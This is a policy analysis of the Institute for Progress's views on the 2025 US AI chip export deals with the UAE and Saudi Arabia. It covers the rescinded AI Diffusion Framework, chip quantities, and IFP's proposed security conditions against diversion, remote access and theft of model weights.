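# The Institute for Progress on US AI chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

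## What did the United States agree with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, has proposed security conditions for exports of advanced AI chips. Companies install these processors by the tens of thousands to train and run AI models, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. IFP does not appear to have published a report specifically on the Gulf chip deals, so the evidence for its view of them comes from a filing it made on a related government program and from remarks by individual fellows, who do not necessarily speak for the institute.

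The deals date from President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf in mid-May 2025. Within a few days, his administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, a Saudi state company announced a large order of Nvidia chips, and the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Some of this fell slightly short of an agreement. The governments published short statements without chip numbers, and the numbers people usually quote come from anonymous sources and, on the Saudi side, from a company press release.

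### Why the Gulf needed permission

An export licence is permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer. It is issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The seller applies, BIS consults other departments, and an approval may come with conditions about where the chips must stay, who may use them and what the buyer must report. BIS also announces a default for each kind of destination, such as a "presumption of approval", under which applications normally succeed, or a "presumption of denial", under which they normally fail.

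The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to more countries, including the UAE, because officials worried that China could get the chips through intermediaries (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). This could happen through diversion, where the chips are passed on to a buyer or country not allowed to have them, or through remote access, where a customer in China rents chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet. Inspectors can catch diversion by counting the racks, but detecting remote access requires checking who the customers are.

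G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company at the centre of the Emirati deal, heightened both worries. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its shareholders, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2025), include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. G42 also had past ties to Huawei, the Chinese technology company that Washington has blacklisted. Under the Biden administration it agreed to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft. Hawkins and colleagues noted that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would ever fully cut those ties, though the UAE repeatedly promised to honour the terms. John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House committee that deals with China, responded to news of the 2025 talks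 by asking for "verifiable guardrails" first.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden presidency. Exporters had until 15 May to comply. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from the same models in the hands of vetted operators. BIS therefore wanted to influence where the chips went and how many could accumulate in one place, rather than keep them all in the United States.

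The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence for chips worldwide, with exceptions that in effect sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips in those countries largely without a licence. China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier, along with most of the world, and could receive large numbers of chips by three routes.

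The simplest route was an ordinary licence. BIS would approve applications by default until a country had used up its allowance for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. The allowance was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up over all the chips. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could get up to twice that allowance.

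A foreign company could obtain more chips by qualifying under the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS created in 2024 to let vetted data centers receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. The company's ceiling in each country was separate from the national allowance and rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the 2027 ceiling as 320,000 H100-equivalents, meaning a mix of chips with the same computing power as 320,000 H100s. That works out to roughly 15,800 TPP per H100, so the national allowance was only about 50,000 H100s.

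The third route was through trusted American cloud companies. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than a quarter outside the allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that for the largest companies, 7 percent would probably have exceeded 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, which implies that each would have had more than 4.5 million worldwide. On their reading, the framework could have let many hundreds of thousands of chips into the Gulf, spread across several companies. A foreign company at its own ceiling would have been about a year behind the frontier.

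Validated status required a company to have no ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies and to remove advanced chips and networking equipment supplied by Chinese companies. Its data centers had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" security standard, and twice a year it had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility. An applicant like G42 also had to explain how it could show that chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long a signal takes to travel to nearby secure servers. It needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models outside the allied countries. It is hard to say whether G42 would have passed, given its links to Huawei. If it had failed, it would have had to compete with every other Emirati buyer for the 50,000 chips.

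The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before its compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS objected to the rule's "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and to the diplomatic harm of treating dozens of countries as second-tier. It promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. The same day, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models, and how companies could guard against diversion.

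Commerce later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that it had only begun to rescind the framework, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process ended. GAO accepted this in a 2026 decision. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that GAO also found the order not to enforce the framework was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and BIS had not submitted it. BIS sent a final replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

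### The Emirati deal

On 15 May, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The fullest official description is the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of AI data center capacity, beginning with 1 gigawatt. American companies would operate the data centers and sell cloud services from them across the region. Only large US cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers" could use the computing power, and the two governments would work together to check who the customers were. The UAE promised stringent measures against diversion, without giving details.

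The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The White House presented the investment as part of a $1.4 trillion, ten-year pledge that the UAE had already made in March, so it is unclear how much of the money was new. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned at the time that such headline sums often include projects already underway.

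The chip terms appear only in press reports. Reuters, in the Malay Mail report, cited two anonymous sources who said a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle for their own data centers in the country. The sources also described a stricter matching investment than the White House did, with G42 having to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. They stressed that the terms could still change, and one said opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day.

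The reported chip imports and the announced campus are on the same scale. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* estimated that 5 gigawatts could ultimately house up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which is five years of imports at 500,000 a year. But the chips would have arrived faster than the buildings. The first project on the site is Stargate UAE, a venture of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Al Otaiba's (2025) *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* gave its size as 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts planned in 2026, enough for about 100,000 chips at Just Security's ratio.

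### G42's share in H100s

The framework's ceiling was in H100-equivalents and the reported deal was in newer chips, so comparing them takes a conversion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put one GB200, a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at about 2.5 H100s. If G42's whole share were chips of that class, then

100,000 chips a year × 2.5 = 250,000 H100-equivalents a year.

The framework would have allowed a vetted foreign company 320,000 chips in total by 2027. G42 would have reached 78 percent of that limit in its first year and passed it about three months into the second. Over three years it would have received 750,000 chips, or 2.3 times the limit. This comparison is favorable to the deal because it assumes G42 would have won validated status. A single year's chips would have been five times the allowance of 50,000 for the whole country.

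In the press, Hawkins and colleagues reported an even higher figure from their sources: 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents for G42 over the lifetime of the deal, about four times what the framework would have permitted. Three years at 250,000 H100-equivalents a year would make only 750,000. It is unclear from the reports whether later shipments would have been of more powerful chips (Reuters mentioned Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin generation as a possibility) or the count ran past 2027, since six years at that rate would make exactly 1.5 million. The difference may not matter much for Washington's concern, because Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought anything above roughly 400,000 within two years would put a Gulf company on track to build data centers of frontier size.

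### The Saudi deal

The Saudi agreement is less well documented than the UAE one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) lists aircraft, gas turbines, arms sales of nearly $142 billion and a plan by the Saudi firm DataVolt to put $20 billion into AI data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States. It does not mention Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns, or any chip sales to the kingdom.

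Humain and Nvidia announced their plans jointly on 13 May (Nvidia 2025). The first phase was a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, also of the Blackwell generation. Beyond that, the companies projected data centers of up to 500 megawatts over five years, with "several hundred thousand" Nvidia processors. Just Security put Saudi Arabia's total at around 1 gigawatt, twice Nvidia's figure, presumably because the country was also buying from other chipmakers.

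If a GB300 counts the same as a GB200, the first order comes to 45,000 H100-equivalents. That would have used nearly all of the framework's basic allowance for Saudi Arabia through the end of 2027. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered 18,000 chips enough for serious commercial work but too few to threaten the American lead. Their judgment did not extend to the five-year plan, which in May 2025 was still a projection by the buyer and the seller.

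### Announcements without licences

None of this was enough for either company to take delivery of chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) pointed out that dropping the framework removed a cap that had not yet taken effect but left in place the older requirement of government approval for chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS still had to issue licences, and the security terms would have to go into those licences or a further agreement between the governments.

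No such terms were public in May. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* provided for a working group within 30 days to implement and monitor the partnership. One of the Reuters sources expected a working group to draw up the security requirements and decide what counted as an advanced chip. In June 2025, five people with knowledge of the Abu Dhabi project told reporters that US officials had not yet decided the security conditions or how to enforce the agreement, according to The New Arab.

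Important terms were still unclear. Just Security asked who would be able to use the data centers remotely, what information Washington would receive and what penalties it could impose. Ownership was also unsettled. If G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented their portion, the reported split of one fifth to four fifths would be a poor guide to who controlled the hardware in a dispute. The United States had leverage through the licences, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years and a buyer who broke the terms could lose access to the next generation. The Gulf governments also had leverage, since they could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or, at the extreme, try to seize the chips.

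G42 and Humain waited until November 2025 for approvals, which covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). G42 had reportedly expected about three times that number every year.

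## What has the Institute for Progress said about the deals?

Searches found no statement on the deals by IFP or its staff from May 2025, and no IFP reaction to the July 2026 rule that gave the UAE much easier access to American chips. The filing dates from December 2025, and a fellow commented on the deals in May 2026. IFP had written earlier, however, about where companies should build AI data centers.

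### Before the deals

The Institute for Progress (IFP) started from the view that AI data centers should be built in the United States. *Compute in America* (2024), the overview of a series of IFP papers, listed this as the first of three goals. It named Saudi and Emirati sovereign wealth funds among the foreign investors seeking a share of the industry, though IFP did not expect American companies to keep the whole market.

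In a later paper in the series for the Institute for Progress, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta warned that most AI training might have to happen abroad unless American power generation grew faster. Transformer, a publication on AI, cited the series in late 2024 for a forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030. Total American generation was likely to grow by only 30 gigawatts.

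Fist told Transformer that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had a record of building power plants quickly and would probably continue to do so. He also thought supplying chips on security conditions was promising and could lead to a "chips-for-peace-style, multilateral governance regime for AI". The phrase recalls Atoms for Peace, a 1950s program through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Tao Burga argued in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that blanket restrictions on dozens of countries hurt American industry and that BIS could set conditions instead. His paper is a chapter of *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), which IFP published with three other organizations.

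The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* proposed addressing the power shortage within the United States by creating regions where federal help with energy and permits would let developers quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, provided they met security requirements. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi is the size of one such cluster.

### The December 2025 filing

IFP comes closest to an institutional position on the deals in its response to a Commerce Department request for comments on the American AI Exports Program. It mentions the Gulf deals there only as a comparison. President Trump ordered the program in July 2025 to promote packages of American AI hardware, software and services abroad, with federal financing, faster export licensing and diplomatic support. IFP submitted its response in December and later made small edits to reflect new events.

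The Institute for Progress saw the deals as evidence that the United States could reach ambitious agreements with foreign partners, but doubted that officials could repeat them in dozens of countries. The deals involved only a few rich partners whose regulations already favored data centers. Even so, the Emirati agreements alone took a year of intensive high-level work before Trump's visit, so that work began under the Biden administration.

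Public funding was also limited. The two agencies likely to finance the program had about $305 billion to lend or guarantee over six years for everything they supported, including energy and transport. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. IFP therefore wanted to spend public money only where it would change the outcome. That ruled out subsidies for Europe, where American companies already lead, and for the Gulf, where large investments were already arriving.

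IFP looked for better candidates among countries with more than 50 million people, a projected GDP above $150 billion and heavy Chinese influence on their technology, excluding America's closest allies and its adversaries. Eleven countries met the criteria, and IFP dropped two of them, Mexico and Pakistan. It suggested starting with large markets such as Brazil and Indonesia and adding a few smaller ones, perhaps Thailand or the Philippines. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each have fewer than 50 million people, so neither would have qualified.

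In the same filing, IFP recommends Indonesia despite calling it a known transshipment point for chips, so it did not leave the Gulf out for being too dangerous. IFP also does not call the Gulf sales a mistake in the filing, or say how many chips would be too many.

The Commerce Department does not seem to have followed the advice on priorities. According to Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Commerce's 2026 call for proposals named no target countries, and the first project the department marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally that already has plenty of American suppliers.

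IFP was also wary of headline figures like those surrounding the Gulf deals. It argued that a promised gigawatt means little if the data center never opens or stands half empty. It cited a 1-gigawatt data center in Kenya that Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024 with American and Kenyan government backing. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly for lack of customers. In 2025, Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* had presented the same partnership as a model for using Gulf money to pay for American cloud infrastructure in poorer countries. The delay weakens the case for that model, because Gulf money cannot make up for a lack of customers.

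IFP proposed to judge export projects by how soon they opened, how much of their capacity customers used and whether those customers renewed contracts. In Abu Dhabi, this would mean ignoring the 5-gigawatt total and watching the 200 megawatts (4 percent) planned for 2026. The appendix on these measures came from a longer memo by Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment. Winter-Levy is one of the most prominent critics of the Gulf deals, so IFP's thinking overlaps somewhat with the critics'.

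### Why IFP prefers US-operated cloud

Foreign customers can buy American AI chips or rent time on them from an American company. The order that created the program did not make clear whether renting counted as an export. IFP asked Commerce to include US-operated cloud, which is computing rented from data centers that American companies run, and ideally to prioritize it for countries that are not close allies.

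IFP argued that selling cloud services is faster than selling chips, because a cloud company can often serve a new customer from an existing data center, while a new one can take years to build. The company can also add capacity as demand grows, and does not have to build in the country until it has customers there. It then keeps earning, because those customers go on paying for computing, software and applications. A Chinese rival would have to beat the American company at all three, whereas a customer that had bought only the chips could run Chinese software on them. Last, IFP argued that cloud services give American companies more control. An American operator can check who its customers are, keep basic records of what they use and cut them off, while a company that sells the chips outright can no longer monitor or control them once they cross the border.

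The filing does not apply this reasoning to the Gulf. By that reasoning, the reported Emirati terms look fairly good, because four fifths of the chips were to go to American companies for their own data centers. G42's fifth and Humain's orders are direct sales, which IFP likes less. The approvals of November 2025 were for those two companies. The argument about speed is weaker in Abu Dhabi, because the campus has to be built from scratch whoever runs it. American control would also be incomplete, because the data centers would depend on Emirati power. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the UAE could at least switch the power off.

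IFP conceded in a footnote that Chinese customers could still get remote access through US-operated cloud services. It listed three attempts to address this: a bill in Congress, a proposed BIS rule on identifying cloud customers, and the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required safeguards against unauthorized training of controlled models. None was in effect when IFP wrote, so American operators could check their customers, but no general rule of this kind required them to.

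To persuade buyers who would rather own the chips, IFP suggested offering cloud projects better federal financing. That might work in Indonesia but seems unlikely to work in Abu Dhabi, where the chairman of G42 also controls about $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth funds, and where the export licence gave Washington much more influence than a cheap loan could.

### Georgia Adamson's article and remarks

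Georgia Adamson, who was a technology fellow at IFP by May 2026, has written more directly about chips for the UAE, but while working elsewhere. In January 2025 she co-wrote *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen, Adamson and colleagues (2025) toured a G42 data center, where G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards. Adamson and her co-authors found no evidence against this, but they were less sure that commercial standards in either country would hold up against state-sponsored hackers as AI improved.

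In April 2025, a month before the deals, Adamson argued for caution in a Lawfare article, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson 2025). She was still a research associate at CSIS at the time. G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese investments and removed Chinese hardware, but she cited a Bloomberg report that the investments had gone to Lunate, another firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon. She also noted that 140 senior Emirati officials had visited China that February to discuss investment, including in new technologies. She concluded that any AI partnership with the UAE was unlikely to be exclusive.

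She did not want to stop the sales altogether. She suggested that if the administration kept the diffusion framework, it could offer the UAE a better classification in return for meeting specific security requirements. Either way, she said, it should attach strict conditions to every shipment and give BIS enough resources to enforce them. She also warned against letting the talks become an exchange of short-term favors. The administration dropped the framework a month later, so it could no longer offer the UAE a better classification.

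Adamson's only reported comments on the deals as an IFP fellow date from a Carnegie Endowment conference on 6 May 2026. *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that she said the Gulf's capital and energy could make it attractive for large data centers, and that she also mentioned the Iranian attacks on data centers there. She said the G42 deal had moved slowly, with only a fraction of the chips approved and none yet delivered. She thought this showed "a certain level of hesitancy" in Congress and the administration about whether such partnerships served American security. Bhakta does not report whether she thought the hesitation was justified. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, replied that uncertain American policy was the bigger problem.

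According to the article, Adamson also placed the UAE in export group "D5", only slightly above China, Russia and Iran. Either she or the reporter made a mistake, because group D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4 until 10 July 2026. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) describes these as the groups for chemical and biological weapons concerns and for missile technology.

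Being in group D:4 was enough to make a licence necessary. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists D:1, D:4 and D:5 as the country groups to which exports of Nvidia's H200 need a licence. The difference between D:4 and D:5 still matters for G42, because the controls also cover any company headquartered in a D:5 country. If the UAE had been in D:5, G42 would have needed licences for its data centers abroad as well.

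### Do large exports to the Gulf serve US interests?

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) made a detailed case for the deals in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argued that American data centers were running short of power, while the Gulf had cheap energy and investors willing to accept lower returns than American companies would. They added that a deal would tie the region to American technology while Huawei had no chips to spare for export. They thought fears of chip diversion were exaggerated, since American companies would run or rent most of the computing. They still wanted inspectors to count the servers in person, because anyone with physical access to a chip can fake the location it reports.

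In *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, Soliman (2025) argues that the Gulf could supply AI to emerging markets across Asia and Africa, and that China would quickly fill the gap if the United States turned such willing partners away. The Middle East Institute later asked Washington to treat the Gulf states as trusted AI allies and speed up their approvals.

The critics doubted that China had much to offer. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), published in *Foreign Policy* a week before the deals, argued that China could not make enough advanced chips even for itself. IFP's filing supports this argument, citing estimates that China produced between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, while American vendors probably produced about 11 million. To match the 500,000 chips a year reported for the UAE, China would have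 had to export at least three fifths of its output, and possibly more than all of it.

The same figures also weaken the critics' argument that chips sold to the Gulf are taken from American companies. The Emirati total is less than 5 percent of the 11 million AI chips, and most of it was meant for American companies anyway. The comparison is rough because the 11 million includes chips well behind Nvidia's best.

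Much then depends on electricity. Mowshowitz saw little reason to send the chips to the Gulf if American companies had the money and electricity to use them at home. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the power shortage was largely a permitting problem, and that Canada or Norway could help if it was not. IFP took the shortage more seriously in its 2024 papers, though it also proposed building at home.

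Some of the best recent evidence for the supporters comes from a paper for the critics' own institution, the Carnegie Endowment. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found that a data center's returns depend most on how soon it gets power. They estimated that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. The United States and the UAE ranked highest among the countries they compared, largely because big projects move fastest there.

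The UAE's speed advantage was small, however. Before the war with Iran, connecting a data center of that size took an average of 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to Just Security. If a year is worth $500 million, two months are worth about $83 million, or roughly 1 percent of the data center's value. On fairly cautious assumptions about wartime delays, shipping and insurance, Just Security expected returns in the UAE to fall below those in the United States.

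US-operated cloud, which IFP prefers, leaves the argument about offshoring unresolved. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agreed that data centers run by American companies carried less risk. But they feared that once one AI developer moved to the Gulf for cheap energy and capital, its competitors would feel compelled to follow, and a strategic industry would end up abroad, though under American management. ChinaTalk noted that an unnamed Trump administration official had told the New York Times that the world's most powerful AI training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE.

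Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have accepted a smaller deal. Under it, American companies could build some data centers with partners such as G42 but would keep their largest and most advanced operations out of the Gulf. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. IFP's filing recommends security measures for large exports but no comparable limit on their size.

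## Which security conditions did it propose, and how would they work?

IFP set out its conditions in Appendix A of its filing on the American AI Exports Program, seven months after the Gulf deals. It wrote them for companies seeking federal support under that program, not for the G42 or Humain licences, but they are still the best guide to what IFP would want from a large sale of chips abroad.

### Why a small leak matters

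IFP worries about diversion because China makes few advanced chips of its own. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, an IFP paper, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI computing power the US and China would each acquire in 2026. Nvidia was then hoping to sell China the B30A, which reportedly had half the performance of its flagship B300 at half the price.

They expected American companies to produce chips equal to 6.89 million B300s, with three quarters going to American buyers and the rest to partner countries. China would produce the equivalent of 167,000. If no American chips reached China, the American lead would be

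6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31 to 1.

To account for smuggling, they started from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that smugglers got 140,000 chips into China in 2024, about 4 percent of American production. The same share in 2026 would equal 276,000 B300s, more than China's own output, and would cut the American lead to between 11 and 12 to 1. Approving the B30A would cut it to about 4 to 1 or less. In the most extreme scenario, where other American chip companies also sold to China and supply could not grow, China would be slightly ahead.

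The smuggling figure is uncertain because it rests on one estimate for one year and treats every smuggled chip as an H100. BIS has also eased its licence reviews for H200s bound for China, so the scenario with no exports no longer matches US policy.

Abu Dhabi's G42 would reportedly get 100,000 chips a year, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 66,000 B300s. By the same rough arithmetic, if China ended up using all of them, the American lead would fall from 31 to about 22. That would be a serious loss, but only a quarter as large as the smuggling that Adamson and colleagues had already assumed. Losing all 500,000 chips reported for the UAE would cut the lead to about 10.

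### Three different risks

A data center in the Gulf could help China through chip diversion, remote access, or the theft of an American model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a hacker or insider who copied them could run the model elsewhere.

The Institute for Progress's conditions aimed to keep chips from foreign adversaries and protect American intellectual property such as model weights. It addressed remote access by Chinese customers mainly in a footnote. Each of these risks needs its own checks, because an inventory helps against smugglers but not against a customer using a false name, and neither an inventory nor a customer check stops a hacker.

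### The basic conditions

Companies are expected to apply to the Exports Program in groups, or consortia. IFP wanted the Commerce Department to attach the following conditions to every package that gives a foreign country direct access to large numbers of advanced chips. IFP did not say which risks each condition addresses, but the wording makes this fairly clear for most of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Main risk |
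|---|---|---|
| Security plan | The consortium describes its staff vetting, physical security and cybersecurity, including how it will report incidents | Stolen weights, removed chips |
| End-use assurances | The consortium certifies that the chips will serve only approved commercial purposes, with no military or surveillance use | Misuse, including by remote customers |
| Ban on moving hardware | The chips stay at the site agreed with the US government before export | Removed chips |
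| Notice of changes | The consortium promptly tells BIS about sales of chips, other material changes of ownership, and any breach or risk of diversion | Removed chips, new owners |
| Records | The consortium logs what arrived, when, and where it is now | Removed chips |
| Audit rights | BIS can inspect the site, and can ask for the records at any time | Removed chips, false assurances |

The conditions work best together. A promise to keep chips in one place is of little use if nobody can check it, and an inspector needs a record of which chips arrived to know which are missing. IFP did not say what would happen to a consortium that broke its promises.

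The conditions in Appendix A cover hardware more thoroughly than customers. Elsewhere in the filing, IFP named customer verification as a possible baseline measure and praised it in the BIS program it used as a model. But Appendix A has no separate requirement to verify customers, and its record-keeping rule covers the chips, not the people using them. An operator could account for every chip while renting half the data center to a Chinese company's subsidiary. The end-use assurances, which are only promises, might forbid this, depending on what counts as an approved purpose.

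IFP suggested that BIS could encourage companies to accept these conditions by handling their licence applications faster. It also argued that companies with good security from the start would suffer less if the US tightened its controls later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened export controls in November 2026 by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). IFP had suggested Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand as early partners for the Exports Program. The new requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the US if the exporter files certain reports, which fits IFP's preference for US-operated cloud.

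### Stricter conditions for high-risk countries

For "high-risk" destinations, IFP asked policymakers to consider three further measures. The first is government-grade security, which would require data centers to follow the main catalogue of security controls for US federal computer systems, the National Security Agency's advice, the FedRAMP High standard and the Pentagon's construction standards. These requirements are the main protection for model weights, and they also address the doubts Adamson and her CSIS co-authors had about relying on commercial security at G42.

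IFP also wanted American chip vendors to build location verification into the chips, so that a consortium could attest that none had gone to China. Finally, the partner government might have to act against chip smuggling itself before its country could receive the chips. The other conditions don't cover this enforcement, because a data center operator cannot search cargo at a port or prosecute a smuggler.

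Elsewhere in the filing, the Institute for Progress recommended confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to shield data during processing, even from the people running the machine. The aim was mainly to reassure foreign customers about privacy, but the institute noted that the technology could also let them test a closed American model on their own premises without direct access to its weights. However, confidential computing makes it harder for operators to tell what customers are using the chips for, because they cannot see inside the customers' work.

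IFP did not say whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia would count as high-risk. Its high-risk category would cover smuggling hubs, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, and countries with a record of working with Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or of using technology for surveillance and other human rights abuses. The UAE would probably qualify, mostly because of Washington's long-standing worries about G42's Chinese ties, but this is an inference. Past dealings with Huawei do not prove work with the Chinese military, and the case for including Saudi Arabia on this ground is weaker.

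An earlier proposal by IFP fellow Tao Burga gives some support for the inference. His chapter on conditional export controls, published on rebuilding.tech, includes a draft list of less trusted destinations that would face tighter limits on small orders. He listed every country in groups D:1 and D:4 because BIS had already restricted chip sales to them in 2023. The UAE was in D:4 at the time. Saudi Arabia also needed licences under the older controls without being under an arms embargo, so it would almost certainly have been on the list too.

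### How the conditions compare with earlier rules

IFP used the Data Center Validated End User program as its template. Freifeld reports in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments* that when BIS launched the program in 2024, a US official said Washington would work with both applicants and their governments on security.

IFP's proposal would still give companies easier access to chips in return for vetting, record-keeping and inspections, but its baseline requirements are lighter than those in the AI Diffusion Framework's version of the program. The framework required every validated company to have FedRAMP High security and a way to confirm the chips' location, while IFP reserved such measures for high-risk destinations. IFP also did not ask companies to remove Chinese equipment or get permission before training the most advanced models.

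The largest difference is that IFP proposed no cap on chips for any country or company. A cap limits the damage if the other safeguards fail. Without one, security depends more on inspections and technical checks, and the possible loss grows with every shipment. But a cap also restricts honest buyers, and the framework's national allowances made them compete for the same quota.

IFP wanted small exports to remain "minimally restricted" so that partnerships could start quickly. It suggested capping the number of chips each customer could buy per year under this rule but did not name a number, although the choice matters a great deal. Burga had criticized the framework's exception for small orders, which let a single firm in many countries receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Smugglers could set up shell companies online for a few thousand dollars, and the exception had no countrywide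 limit. He wanted to lower the limit per firm to 200 in less trusted countries, unless the chips had certified security features.

Smugglers reportedly got 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Buying that many would have taken 83 shell companies with a limit of 1,700 chips each, or 700 companies with a limit of 200. The extra companies would still have cost little compared with chips worth about $25,000 each, so the lower limit would work mainly by making a large operation easier to notice.

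### Can an auditor count the racks?

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a leader of the team that negotiated the Gulf deals, thought physical diversion was easy to prevent. He said AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an auditor can "just visit the data center and count server racks". He called this a "trust but verify" approach.

Sacks had a point about scale. G42's reported yearly share of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and an inspector would quickly notice if a few hundred racks disappeared. But Zvi Mowshowitz replied in ChinaTalk that smugglers could remove the chips and leave dummies in their place. To rule that out, an inspector would have to check every chip, or at least a good random sample, against a list, which IFP's record-keeping condition would supply.

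Mowshowitz also thought that remote access was a much more likely route than smuggling, and counting racks does nothing to detect it.

BIS may also lack the staff for serious inspections, which would make the audit rights IFP proposed of little use. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, recalled that Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, had told him in 2022 that Commerce had two people doing site inspections in China. That number does not cover the Gulf, where access should be easier, but Schneider added that the bureau's budget had barely grown since. Burga called BIS "chronically underfunded and understaffed".

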